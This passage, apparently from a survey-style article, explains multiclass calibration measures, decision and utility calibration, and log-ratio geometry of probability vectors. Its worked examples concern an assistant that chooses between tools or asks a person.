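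The fixed-answer model is strange because its vector completely determines the right answer, yet neighbouring vectors have unrelated answers. Anyone with a table of vectors and answers could turn it into a perfect classifier. Real models are more likely to be overconfident across a whole region of the simplex. So with many options, a test on a few thousand cases can support canonical calibration only if we also assume that errors change gradually from one vector to the next.

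### Weaker requirements with cheaper tests

Gopalan and colleagues look for a requirement that is stronger than classwise calibration but still feasible to test. Let yₖ be 1 if option k is right and 0 otherwise. An auditor chooses a weight wₖ(v) between −1 and 1 for each option, depending on the stated vector, and computes

E[ Σₖ wₖ(v) (yₖ − vₖ) ]

This is zero for a canonically calibrated model, whatever the weights. If the auditor may use any weights, the check is equivalent to canonical calibration. Restricting the weights gives weaker notions, including confidence, top-label and classwise calibration.

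Projected smooth calibration allows only weights of the form φ(a₁v₁ + … + a_K v_K), where each aᵢ is between −1 and 1 and φ never changes faster than its argument. If aᵢ is 1 for lookups and address changes and 0 for the other tools, the argument is the stated probability of a routine message, and weights based on it can detect the error in the table of four vectors above. If a model has a small projected smooth error, then for every subset of options, its summed probability is close to the prediction of some calibrated yes/no forecaster. That forecaster can differ between subsets, so there may be no single calibrated vector close to the model's own.

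The test needs K^(O(1/α)) cases and a similar amount of computing time. This is polynomial in K for a fixed α, but at α = 0.1 the exponent is on the order of ten, and 150¹⁰ is about 6 × 10²¹. An operator who cares only about subsets of at most m options can replace K with m in the number of cases, which greatly reduces it when m is two or three. Gopalan and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm has a running time polynomial in both K and 1/α. Sharp cut-offs such as "act if the total is at least 0.8" are even harder. Decision calibration, which includes them, needs only polynomially many cases but probably more than polynomial computing time.

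Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*, keep the whole vector but change how the errors add up. They multiply the gap for each option in each cell by the cell's share of all cases, and combine the results as

error = ( Σ (share of cases × gap)^p )^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ECE over cells of the simplex, and as p grows it approaches the largest single term. For every p above 1, their algorithm can correct a given model to an error of ε while hardly raising its squared loss. The number of cases it needs grows only logarithmically with K. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 100 cases when p is infinite, 40,000 when p is 2 and 10²⁸ when p is 1.1.

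The savings come from ignoring rare cells, since a cell with a tiny share of the cases can add only a tiny term. Suppose a model spreads its predictions evenly over 10,000 cells, and in each one the chosen option's probability is 0.2 too high and another option's is 0.2 too low. The error is 0.4 with p = 1, 0.003 with p = 2 and 0.00002 with p infinite. With any p well above 1, a model that is overconfident by 20 points on every case would look almost perfect, which makes the measure a poor basis for deciding when software may act alone.

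### Estimating the error from labelled cases

Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, avoid cells by comparing pairs of cases. For each case they subtract the stated vector from the outcome. If the assistant states (0.62, 0.25, 0.08, 0.05) and the lookup is right, the residual is (0.38, −0.25, −0.08, −0.05). They multiply the residuals of two cases entry by entry, add up the products, and weight the total by a kernel, a function that is large when the two stated vectors are close. Two messages with this same vector contribute 0.22 if the lookup is right for both, and −0.41 if one needs a lookup and the other a refund. The squared kernel calibration error is the average over all pairs:

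E[ k(v, v′) × Σⱼ (yⱼ − vⱼ)(y′ⱼ − v′ⱼ) ]

Under canonical calibration, the residuals average zero at every predicted vector, so the products of residuals from independent cases also average zero. If the model is overconfident in some region, residuals there tend to point the same way and the average product is positive. Averaging over all pairs of different cases gives an unbiased estimate without the noise floor of ECE, and does not require estimating the true frequencies. Widmann and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of kernels, the error is zero only if the model is canonically calibrated.

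They tested the method on simulated sets of 250 predictions over ten options. Tests based on large-sample approximations raised false alarms at about the chosen rate and usually detected the two miscalibrated models. A standard test based on ECE rejected the calibrated model too often. But the two miscalibrated models had large faults. In one, half of the right answers were option 1 whatever the prediction, and in the other, the right answers were unrelated to the predictions.

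The kernel's width determines how gradually errors must change for the test to detect them. For the fixed-answer model, the residuals of neighbouring vectors are unrelated and cancel out, so the test would detect nothing until vectors began to repeat. The kernel's shape also matters. For yes/no forecasts, *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* shows that an error based on the Laplace kernel tracks the distance to calibration, while one based on the Gaussian kernel can be exponentially small for a clearly miscalibrated forecaster. Widmann and colleagues used a Laplace-type kernel in their experiments but did not settle which kernel to use in general. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) later simplified the measure and reduced the computation it requires.

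The kernel error has no natural unit, so the useful result is a p-value, which is the probability that a calibrated model would produce an error at least this large. The p-value doesn't measure how much money a wrong threshold would cost. Lane also points out that a test will reject any real model if the sample is large enough.

Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, estimate the size of the error directly. For each case, they estimate the outcome frequencies near its stated vector by averaging the outcomes of all the other cases, with more weight on cases whose stated vectors are closer. They then subtract the stated probabilities and average the absolute differences. The weights come from Dirichlet distributions, which put no probability outside the simplex. A number called the bandwidth controls how quickly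 the weights fall with distance.

The estimate converges to the true error if the density of the model's vectors has no sudden jumps. A model that returns only a few distinct vectors, or many exact zeros, violates this assumption. In simulations with four and eight options, the estimates approached the known error, but estimates from cells were still poor with 20,000 cases. Computing time grows with the square of the number of cases.

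The estimator's weak point is its bandwidth. Popordanoska and colleagues chose it by maximum likelihood, but *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* shows that, as the sample grows, this method favours bandwidths so narrow that the estimated frequencies just copy the outcome of the nearest case. Suppose that in some region the first of three options is right 90% of the time and the second 10%. The vector (0.9, 0.1, 0) is then perfectly calibrated, but its estimated error is 0.2 when the nearest case's outcome is the first option and 1.8 when it is the second, which averages 0.36. The overconfident vector (0.99, 0.01, 0) has a true error of 0.18 but an average estimated error of only 0.22, so the estimator would rank it as the better of the two.

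Popordanoska and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, to twelve image classifiers with ordinary training. Surprisingly, the estimated canonical error rose for eleven of them. The researchers conclude that temperature scaling does not improve canonical calibration. That could be right, but the increase may partly come from narrow bandwidths, which would raise the estimated error of a method that flattens overconfident vectors.

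The bandwidth paper's remedy relies on the fact that a proper score is the sum of calibration error and refinement loss. For squared error, noise in the estimated frequencies raises the estimated calibration error and lowers the estimated refinement loss by the same amount, so it cancels in their sum. The method therefore picks the bandwidth for which that sum best matches the observed squared errors.

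*Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* uses the same split to extend the Dirichlet-kernel method to other scores, including log loss. The extended method estimates the refinement loss from the kernel frequencies and subtracts it from the model's average score. It works for any proper score whose associated convex function is differentiable, and its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of cases. It still depends on neighbouring cases, which become scarcer as options are added.

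The learned correction in *V-ECE* does not require neighbouring cases, and the method can estimate errors based on absolute gaps, squared error or log loss. It was the most accurate of five multiclass estimators in its own benchmark, which was built from real classifiers and had known true errors. The method assumes that the learning algorithm can find the pattern in the errors. For the fixed-answer model, the algorithm would find no pattern, so the method would report an error near zero. A clearly positive V-ECE is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a value near zero is much weaker evidence of calibration.

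### Known distributions and groups of annotators

All these difficulties arise because a labelled case shows which option was right but not how probable each option was. For a dice roll, a researcher can calculate the true probabilities and compare the model's whole vector with them on a single case. The expected Brier score is the squared distance between the stated and true probabilities, plus a term for the randomness of the outcome. This comparison is stricter than canonical calibration, because the vector has to be right for each input, not just on average over all inputs that receive the same vector. A model that always returns the base rates is canonically calibrated but would fail this stricter check.

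In *Intern-Decision*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot of this kind on a four-billion-parameter model that returns option probabilities directly. They wrote 96 questions about dice, lotteries, faulty sensors and similar random experiments, and computed the exact probabilities. One question lists the numbers 1 to 8 as options for the roll of a fair six-sided die, so the correct vector has six entries of 1/6 and two zeros. Even this vector has an expected Brier score of 5/6, all from the randomness of the roll.

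| Model | Expected Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.595 | 0.130 |
| Intern-Decision before temperature scaling | 0.628 | 0.213 |
| Intern-Decision after temperature scaling | 0.550 | 0.089 |

Zhu and colleagues fitted the temperature, 1.99, on separate data. The randomness is the same for all three rows, so the 0.078 fall in Intern-Decision's Brier score comes entirely from a smaller squared distance from the true probabilities. The Brier score and the calibration error both improved in all six categories of question.

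The comparison of calibration errors with Jev is less clear because the pilot used Jev's rescaled "confidence" number instead of its top probability. On one question, Jev's top probability was 0.82 and its confidence was 0.63. The Brier scores avoid this problem because they compare whole vectors.

That question was the Monty Hall puzzle. A prize is behind one of three doors, the player picks one, and a host who knows where the prize is opens an empty door. The player's door has the prize with probability 1/3 and the other closed door with probability 2/3. Intern-Decision gave the other door 0.65 before temperature scaling and 0.58 after it. Temperature scaling flattened every vector, which helped on average but moved this nearly correct one further from the true probabilities.

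The pilot has only 48 distinct settings, eight in each category, because each question appears twice with the options in opposite orders. The questions also state the rules of the experiment exactly, which customers' messages never do. In the category closest to everyday evidence, which includes defect screening and repeated medical-style tests, Intern-Decision's calibration error after scaling was still 0.21.

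Nobody can calculate the true probabilities for ordinary text and images, but the answers of many annotators can approximate them. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) scores models against the answers of 100 annotators per item. Because some of the models had learned from annotators' answers, it also trained models on the answers of 80 annotators and tested them on those of the other 20, and its conclusions held. The number of annotators matters because the share who choose each option is a noisy estimate of the true share. If the true shares are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a model that predicts them exactly still has an expected squared distance of 0.11 from the shares among five independent annotators, 0.027 among 20 and 0.005 among 100.

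Most data sets keep only the majority vote, which turns a 60–40 split among annotators into a certainty. In a simulated example from *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), three standard correction methods fitted to majority votes reduced the measured ECE but increased the error against the true distribution. On real data, the error left after temperature scaling rose with annotator disagreement, so it was largest on the ambiguous cases that most need a person's judgement.

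Temperature scaling can still bring a model closer to the annotators. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) rated the severity of cyberbullying in three classes, and temperature scaling closed half the gap in fit to the annotators' answers without using the distribution of those answers. For severity, the model should arguably output the spread of opinion. But whether a customer was charged twice is a matter of fact, and if 30% of annotators misread the message, a model that matches them will give the wrong probability.

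## Calibration for the decisions people make

Suppose an assistant has three tools, and its probabilities that each is the right one are (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) for one message and (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) for another. Tool 1 is the top choice both times, with probability 0.90. Running tool 1 has a loss of 0 if it is right, 1 if tool 2 was right, and 50 if tool 3 was right. Asking a person always has a loss of 2. For the first message, the expected loss of running tool 1 is 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 0.59, so the assistant should run it. For the second, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1 + 0.09 × 50 = 4.51, so the assistant should ask a person.

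No threshold on the top probability can separate the two messages. If both vectors are accurate and equally common, the average loss is 2.55 for running tool 1 every time and 2 for asking every time, but only 1.30 for a rule that uses the whole vector. Now suppose the model swaps the last two probabilities on every message. Tool 1 is still right 90% of the time, so the model passes both the confidence check and the top-label check. But the assistant now runs tool 1 on the dangerous messages and asks about the harmless ones. The predicted loss is still 1.30, but the actual loss is 3.26, worse than asking every time.

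A classwise check would catch this error, because tool 3 is right 9% of the time when the model gives it 1%. It would still miss errors in sums of probabilities, such as the stated 80% chance of a routine message when the true chance was 60%. Suppose automating a non-routine message carries a loss of 1, and having a person handle any message carries a loss of 0.3. The stated 80% puts the expected loss from automation at 0.2, which is lower than the loss from using a person, but the actual expected loss is 0.4, which is higher.

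### Cost matrices

A cost matrix lists what each action costs for each option that might turn out to be right.

| Action | Tool 1 right | Tool 2 right | Tool 3 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tool 1 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Ask a person | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The actions don't have to match the options. If action a costs ℓ(a, k) when option k is right, its expected cost under the vector p is

Σₖ pₖ ℓ(a, k)

and the Bayes decision is the action with the smallest expected cost. A matrix of payoffs works equally well. Subtracting each action's payoff from the best payoff available for the same right option turns it into costs, as *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) points out.

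With two options, the rule reduces to a threshold. If acting wrongly incurs a loss of c₁ and wrongly holding back incurs a loss of c₂, acting has the lower expected loss when the probability that action is needed exceeds c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). *TypedBench* assigns a loss of 20 to a missed phishing email and 1 to a false alarm, so a system should flag any email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or about 5%.

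With three options, the boundary between two actions is a line across the triangle of probability vectors. For the matrix above, that line is p₂ + 50p₃ = 2. When the top probability is 0.90, the boundary is at p₃ = 0.039, and the assistant should ask if p₃ is higher. A cut-off on the top probability alone would have to be at least 0.96 to be safe however the rest is split between tools 2 and 3. With that cut-off, the assistant would send the harmless first message to a person.

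### Decision calibration

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, start from a vendor who sells one model to many users with different costs. They define calibration for a stated set of loss functions, which are cost matrices, and a stated set of decision rules, which turn a probability vector into an action. Let Y be the option that is right, and let Ŷ be a random draw from the model's own vector p(X). The model is decision calibrated if, for every loss ℓ and every rule δ in the two sets with the same actions,

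E[ℓ(δ(p(X)), Ŷ)] = E[ℓ(δ(p(X)), Y)]

The left side is the average loss a user would predict from the model's vectors alone, and the right side is the average loss the user actually incurs. The rules are usually the Bayes decisions for the losses in the set, in which case the definition gives users two guarantees.

The first is accurate loss estimation: a user who follows the Bayes decision can work out the average loss before any outcomes arrive. This is useful when outcomes arrive late or never, as when a hospital can't follow up all its patients. The second is no regret, which means that no other rule in the set would have given the user a lower average loss. This holds because the true loss of the user's rule equals its predicted loss, and the user's rule was chosen to minimise predicted loss. Any other rule in the set therefore has a predicted loss at least as high, and its true loss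 equals its predicted loss. If the two sides of the definition differ by up to ε, the regret is at most 2ε.

Both guarantees hold on average over all cases, not for a single message or patient. The second also depends on how many loss functions the set contains. With only one, it compares the user's rule with itself. Suppose the assistant sees two kinds of message equally often. Running tool 1 has a predicted loss of 1.9 on the first kind and 1.5 on the second, but the true losses are 0.4 and 3. The assistant runs the tool on both, since asking has a loss of 2. The predicted and true averages are both 1.7, so the model passes, although asking about the second kind would have lowered the average to 1.2. Adding a second loss function, in which asking has a loss of 1.7, exposes the error because its Bayes decision is to ask about the first kind and run the tool on the second.

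Zhao and colleagues show that each of the older definitions corresponds to a particular set of losses. Confidence calibration covers decisions where every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a fixed loss between 0 and 1. It doesn't cover decisions where one mistake has a loss of 1 and another has a loss of 50. Classwise calibration covers yes/no decisions about one option at a time, with the choice to abstain. Canonical calibration covers all losses, with any number of actions.

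Measuring decision calibration requires averaging the differences between predicted and realised loss across test cases before taking the absolute value. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) takes the absolute difference on each case and then averages, which makes even perfect probabilities look miscalibrated. For messages whose accurate probability vector is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), the predicted loss is 0.59 and the realised loss is 0, 1 or 50, so the average absolute difference is 1.06.

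### Why limiting the actions helps

Canonical calibration takes exponentially many cases to test, but most users choose between only a few actions, such as running a tool or asking a person. Any loss with two actions divides the simplex into two regions with a flat boundary, and a loss with A actions divides it into at most A regions. Zhao and colleagues prove that a model is decision calibrated for all losses with A actions exactly when the average stated vector in each region of every such division matches the frequencies of the right options there. A test can therefore average over a few large regions instead of many small cells, and the number of cases it needs grows only polynomially with A, K and 1/ε.

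A user whose loss function is fixed gives up nothing by settling for this. Zhao and colleagues show that if we replace each vector with the average of all vectors that lead to the same action ("run tool 1" or "ask"), the two resulting vectors are canonically calibrated and lead to the same actions as before.

The correction method looks for the division with the largest mismatch, shifts the vectors in each region by the average error there, and repeats. It stops after a number of rounds proportional to A/ε². With enough data, it hardly raises the squared error.

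The worst division is hard to find. Checking one boundary is quick, but a flat boundary can split 1,000 vectors in about 170 million ways when there are four tools, and in about 3 × 10²¹ ways when there are ten. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the search is as hard as fitting a linear classifier to noisy labels. Under a standard assumption about random logical formulas, no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in K, even for two actions. Zhao and colleagues instead replace the sharp boundary with a gradual one and search by gradient descent, which may miss the worst case. If the search finds a large mismatch that persists on fresh data, the mismatch is real, but finding none doesn't show that the model is decision calibrated.

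### What recalibrating for decisions achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on HAM10000, a collection of skin images with seven diagnoses, using a classifier that was right about 90% of the time. In their main illustration, a hospital chooses whether to treat. Not treating a malignant condition incurs a large loss, and treating a benign one incurs a moderate loss. The hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss before recalibration, and almost equal to it afterwards.

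They also drew 500 random loss functions with three actions. Both the average and the largest gap between predicted and true loss shrank within about five rounds, and by more than with Dirichlet calibration, an earlier method for correcting whole probability vectors. The true losses fell only slightly, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, so the main gain was better loss estimates, with only slightly better decisions. Each loss value was drawn independently from a normal distribution, so the best action for a melanoma was arbitrary. A real loss matrix, in which one mistake is far worse than the others, might give a different result.

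On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 40,000 images for recalibration, the method still narrowed the gap, but by less than it did with ten classes, and it overfitted more easily. Dirichlet calibration did much worse on ImageNet.

### Utility calibration

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, ask for less than optimal decisions. They want users to be able to trust the predicted benefit of using the model. A utility function u(p, k) gives the benefit, between −1 and 1, when the model's vector is p and option k is right. It already includes whatever the user does with the vector. The predicted utility is

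v(p) = Σₖ pₖ u(p, k)

and the utility calibration error is

sup over intervals I of |E[(u(p, Y) − v(p)) × 1{v(p) ∈ I}]|

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words, take all the cases whose predicted utility lies in some interval, find the average gap between realised and predicted utility, and multiply it by the share of cases in the interval. The error is the largest such product over all intervals.

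Measuring the error within intervals reveals the mistake that a single average hid. In the example with predicted costs of 1.9 and 1.5, an interval around 1.5 contains half the cases, with a gap of 1.5, so the error is 0.75 in units of cost. But utilities must lie between −1 and 1. If the operator divides all costs by 50 to fit that range, the error becomes 0.015, which looks negligible. One very large cost in the matrix can shrink every reported error in this way, so an operator should convert the error back into costs before judging it.

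If u is 1 when the top answer is right and 0 otherwise, the predicted utility is the top probability, and the definition becomes a version of confidence calibration without fixed bins. If u is 1 when option k is right, taking the worst result over all k gives a version of classwise calibration. Searching over all intervals also catches errors that cancel within a fixed bin. In an example from Hegazy and colleagues, a model states 0.45 and 0.55 equally often. It is right 5% of the time when it states 0.45 and 95% of the time when it states 0.55. With three equal bins, its ECE is zero, but its utility calibration error is 0.2.

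The search for the worst interval has its own noise floor, because it finds some error even when the model is calibrated. If we sort a calibrated model's cases by predicted utility, the running total of the errors is a random walk, and the total error in the worst interval is the distance between the walk's highest and lowest points. Divided by the number of cases n, this distance is about 1.6σ/√n on average, where σ is the standard deviation of a single error. For 1,000 answers with top probabilities near 0.8, the floor is 0.02. For 1,000 messages with predicted probabilities like (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), it is about 0.25 in units of loss, compared with a predicted loss of 0.59, because about ten mistakes with very high losses dominate the total.

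For a user who acts whenever the predicted utility exceeds some threshold, Hegazy and colleagues prove that no order-preserving correction can improve the average result by more than twice the utility calibration error. A correction that changes the order of the cases might help a lot more. For example, the vectors (0.97, 0, 0.03) and (0.774, 0.2, 0.026) both give running tool 1 a predicted loss of 1.5. If they are equally common and their true losses are 0.5 and 2.5, the errors cancel in every interval of predicted utility and the utility calibration error is zero, even though the user should ask about the second kind. Decision calibration for all two-action losses would detect these errors, because a flat boundary can separate the two vectors.

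*Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (Futami, Huang and Takeuchi, 2026) addresses a related kind of cancellation, between errors at different branching points in a tree of options. For the four-tool assistant, the tree might first separate routine messages from the rest and then separate refunds from complaints. The gap between realised and predicted utility is exactly the sum of one contribution from each branching point, so if a model overrates its utility by 0.1 at the first and underrates it by 0.1 at a later one, the total can be zero. The paper's measure takes the largest contribution instead of the sum, which also shows which branch to repair. On records of seriously ill hospital patients, a correction based on the sum lowered the average utility calibration error from 0.167 to 0.039, and a branch-by-branch correction lowered it about as much, to 0.036.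 The branch-by-branch correction had a clearer advantage in simulations, where the errors it left at individual branches shrank with more data, while those left by the sum-based correction remained.

### Answering one user and certifying for all

For a single utility function fixed in advance, the number of cases needed to estimate the error accurately does not depend on K. Most vendors have many customers, and Hegazy and colleagues distinguish two promises a vendor might make them. Under interactive measurability, a moderately large labelled sample gives accurate estimates for every utility in a class at once, so a customer can bring any cost matrix in the class and learn the error for it. Under proactive measurability, an algorithm can also find the worst utility in the class in reasonable time, so the vendor can certify the model for everyone in advance.

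Estimating a model's calibration error for a given utility is much easier than finding the utility with the largest error. With K options and linear utilities, where the benefit depends only on which option is right, roughly K/ε² cases (ignoring logarithms) are enough to estimate the error for every utility to within ε. Finding the worst utility requires a search over directions in the simplex, much like the search in decision calibration, and no known method is fast in general. A vendor can therefore tell a customer how large the error is for that customer's utility, but cannot rule out that another customer would do badly.

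Hegazy and colleagues report the spread of errors over 1,500 randomly drawn utilities, rather than the worst case, for an ImageNet classifier with several corrections. The last column below gives the largest error over all classwise utilities and all "top-k" utilities, which count an answer as useful if the right option is among the k most probable.

| Correction | Brier score | ECE of the top probability | Worst utility error |
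|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.216 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| Vector scaling | 0.227 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Dirichlet | 0.213 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Patching | 0.216 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Vector scaling, which rescales each option's logit separately, has a higher ECE than temperature scaling but a lower utility error, so the choice between them depends on the measure. Patching, which repeatedly corrects the worst interval it finds, came first in the last column, but it had been fitted to the same class of utilities. The random utilities gave a different order again. Vector scaling did best when the benefit depended on the rank of the right option and worst when the benefit depended on the option itself. In several other experiments, a correction made the spread of errors worse than no correction. Random payoffs over a thousand classes are a poor guide for a customer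 with one ruinous mistake to avoid, but they do show that "better calibrated" has no single meaning when payoffs vary.

### Nonlinear losses and a softer rule

With a fixed list of options, an expected cost is always a weighted sum of the probabilities. But when the outcome is a set of quantities, such as the returns on several investments, and the model predicts only their averages, those averages may not determine the expected cost. For example, a risk-averse investor considers a loss twice as large to be more than twice as bad. The usual remedy is to describe each outcome by a longer list of m features, chosen so that the cost is a weighted sum of them, but m can be enormous or even infinite.

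Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* that if users always take the action with the lowest predicted loss, any test of decision calibration needs at least on the order of √m cases. In their proof, noise in the outcomes masks a small bias, and some user's decision boundary picks out exactly the cases that have it.

The obstacle disappears if users follow a smoothed rule, taking action a with probability proportional to exp(−β × predicted loss of a). A larger β makes the choice sharper. Under this rule, the number of cases needed depends on the number of actions, A, and the permitted error, but not on m. The method also corrects the model without increasing its squared error. However, the no-regret guarantee weakens by (log A + 1)/β for losses between 0 and 1.

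This looks like a poor trade-off for an assistant that can make serious mistakes. With two actions, keeping the extra term to 0.05 requires a β of about 34. If we divide the losses in the three-tool example by 50 and apply the rule, the assistant would run tool 1 only 72% of the time on the safe message, and still 15% of the time on the dangerous one. The result makes more sense as a model of how a large group of people respond to a forecast.

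### When nobody knows the costs

All of this assumes that somebody can write down a cost matrix, and vendors generally leave that to their customers. *Marimba* (2026), which describes a typed decision model for speech, sets no threshold for automated action and asks deployers to specify the costs, the escalation path and the policy for human review. Many deployers couldn't say whether a wrong refund is 20 or 50 times as bad as a needless question, but they may know which mistake is worse. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), for example, treats letting a harmful input through as the critical error and blocking a harmless one as the lower priority.

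Such a ranking is not enough to choose an action, because the choice also depends on c, the cost of running tool 1 when tool 3 was right, which was 50 above. If c is 10, the assistant should run the tool on both messages, and if c is 500, it should ask about both. Running the tool has the lower expected cost on the first message whenever c is below 191, and asking has the lower expected cost on the second whenever c is above 22. A deployer who is confident only that c is between 25 and 190 therefore knows enough to have the assistant run the tool on the first message and ask about the second. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes the corresponding point that calibration matters most where two actions have equal expected costs.

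For yes/no forecasts, theory goes further and covers all possible payoffs together. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes the calibration decision loss, the most that any user with bounded payoffs could lose by trusting the forecasts. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) show that no finite sample is enough to measure this loss when every possible correction of the forecasts is allowed. A reasonably sized sample is enough if corrections may merge forecasts but not reverse their order. They also prove that isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the outcomes, does nearly as well as the best such correction for all proper losses at once. A vendor can therefore use this one standard correction without knowing its users' payoffs.

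This works because every yes/no cost problem comes down to thresholds on a single number. With K options and A actions, the cost matrix has A × K entries, and no single ordering of the cases suits everyone. In practice, the deployer can instead define a family of costs by listing the available actions and a plausible range for each cost, and check predicted against realised costs across that family. Futami and colleagues stress that users have to choose the family before seeing the test data, and that the results do not extend to decisions outside it. If the company later adds a tool that can close customers' accounts, it has to repeat the check.

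Zhao and colleagues assume that a loss depends only on the action and the right option, so a fixed matrix also leaves out costs that vary from message to message. Suppose half of all refunds are for 20 euros and half are for 500, and the model gives every refund a 5% chance of being a mistake. If the true rates are 2% for small refunds and 8% for large ones, the 5% is right on average, but the predicted loss averages 13 euros per refund and the actual loss about 20. Futami and colleagues use a definition that allows checks on chosen groups of inputs, so an operator can test small and large refunds separately, though each test then has fewer cases.

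## Log-ratio geometry of probability vectors

Log-ratio geometry compares probability vectors by ratios instead of differences. Suppose a model gives a dangerous option a probability of 0.0001 on messages where that option is right 1% of the time. The model has understated the danger by a factor of 100. Most calibration measures subtract one number from the other and get a gap of 0.0099, the same as for a model that states 0.5 when the true frequency is 0.5099.

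The geometry comes from the statistics of compositions, which are lists of the parts of a whole, such as the shares of different minerals in a rock. John Aitchison presented the approach to the Royal Statistical Society in January 1982, as *Aitchison’s Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* (2022) recounts. Its premise is that proportions carry information only about ratios. In *Compositional Data Analysis*, Aitchison illustrates this with a planter of water, soil and seed. In the evening the proportions are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and the next morning they are 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Rain may have doubled the water, or wind may have blown away half the soil and half the seed. We can't tell which from the proportions, but we can tell that the ratio of water to soil has doubled.

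Probabilities sum to one, so their ratios determine them completely. Ratios are convenient because they stay the same when an option is removed and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If an application rules out the third option in (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the other two become (0.78, 0.22), and the first is still 3.5 times as probable as the second. Aitchison generalizes this as subcompositional coherence, the principle that two analysts who look at overlapping lists should reach the same conclusions about the options they share.

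### Perturbation and powering

The geometry has two basic operations. Perturbation multiplies two vectors entry by entry and rescales the result to sum to one:

p ⊕ q = (p₁q₁, …, p_K q_K) / Σⱼ pⱼqⱼ

Bayes' rule is a perturbation. Suppose an assistant gives probabilities of 0.7 to a lookup, 0.2 to a refund and 0.1 to a complaint. The customer then adds a sentence that is four times as common in refund requests, and twice as common in complaints, as in lookup requests. Multiplying the probabilities by (1, 4, 2) gives 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2, and dividing by their total of 1.7 gives the updated vector (0.41, 0.47, 0.12).

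Powering raises every entry to the same power α and rescales:

α ⊙ p = (p₁^α, …, p_K^α) / Σⱼ pⱼ^α

Powering the vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives (0.52, 0.28, 0.20) with α = 1/2 and (0.91, 0.07, 0.02) with α = 2. Perturbation acts as addition, and powering acts as multiplication by a number. The uniform vector acts as zero, since perturbing by it changes nothing.

### Three sets of coordinates

Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into ordinary additions. Three transforms do this, and they differ in what they compare each probability with. For (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), they give:

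| Transform | Coordinates | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | ln(p₁/p₃), ln(p₂/p₃) | 1.95, 0.69 |
| Centred | ln(pₖ/g) for each option, where g is the geometric mean | 1.07, −0.19, −0.88 |
| Isometric | ln(p₁/p₂)/√2, √(2/3) × ln(√(p₁p₂)/p₃) | 0.89, 1.08 |

The geometric mean here is the cube root of 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.241. Centred log-ratios always sum to zero. The Aitchison norm is their ordinary length:

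√(1.07² + 0.19² + 0.88²) = 1.39

It measures how far the vector is from uniform. The Aitchison distance between two vectors is the length of the difference between their centred log-ratios:

d(p, q) = √( Σₖ (ln(pₖ/g(p)) − ln(qₖ/g(q)))² )

The isometric coordinates have the same length, 1.39, and use only K − 1 numbers. The additive coordinates are easier to read, but their length depends on the baseline. It is 2.07 with the third option as the baseline and 1.43 with the second. Aitchison warns against treating the length of the additive coordinates as a distance.

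Isometric coordinates can be chosen in many ways, and a tree of options can determine a useful set. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (Yamada, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constructs such coordinates for any tree, including trees where a branch splits three or more ways. For the four-tool assistant, one coordinate would compare routine tools with the rest, a second would compare a lookup with an address change, and a third would compare a refund with a complaint. The vector (0.62, 0.25, 0.08, 0.05) has coordinates of about 0.70, 1.41 and 1.13. Yamada and colleagues tested the method on bacteria and cell types and left its use on classifiers mostly to future work.

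### Logits and temperature

A neural network's logits are log-ratio coordinates, apart from an additive constant. The assistant's logits were 2.0, 1.1, 0 and −0.5, with a mean of 0.65. Subtracting the mean gives 1.35, 0.45, −0.65 and −1.15, which are the centred log-ratios of its probability vector. Yamada and colleagues prove that this holds for any softmax output.

In these coordinates, Bayes' rule becomes vector addition. The likelihoods (1, 4, 2) have centred log-ratios of (−0.69, 0.69, 0). Adding these to the prior's coordinates, (1.07, −0.19, −0.88), gives the updated vector's coordinates, (0.37, 0.51, −0.88), apart from rounding.

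Temperature scaling divides all the logits by T, so it is powering with α = 1/T. It keeps the vector's direction and divides its length by T. Increasing T moves the vector along a straight line towards the uniform vector, and decreasing T towards zero moves it outwards along the same line, towards the corner for its top option. Most of these lines look curved on an ordinary drawing of the triangle.

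Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out that temperature scaling needs only the probabilities, since raising them to the power 1/T and renormalizing gives the same result as dividing the original logits by T. They also explain that, of all vectors with the same entropy as the scaled vector, the scaled vector is the closest to the original, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, a temperature of about 2.7 turns (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) into (0.62, 0.26, 0.12).

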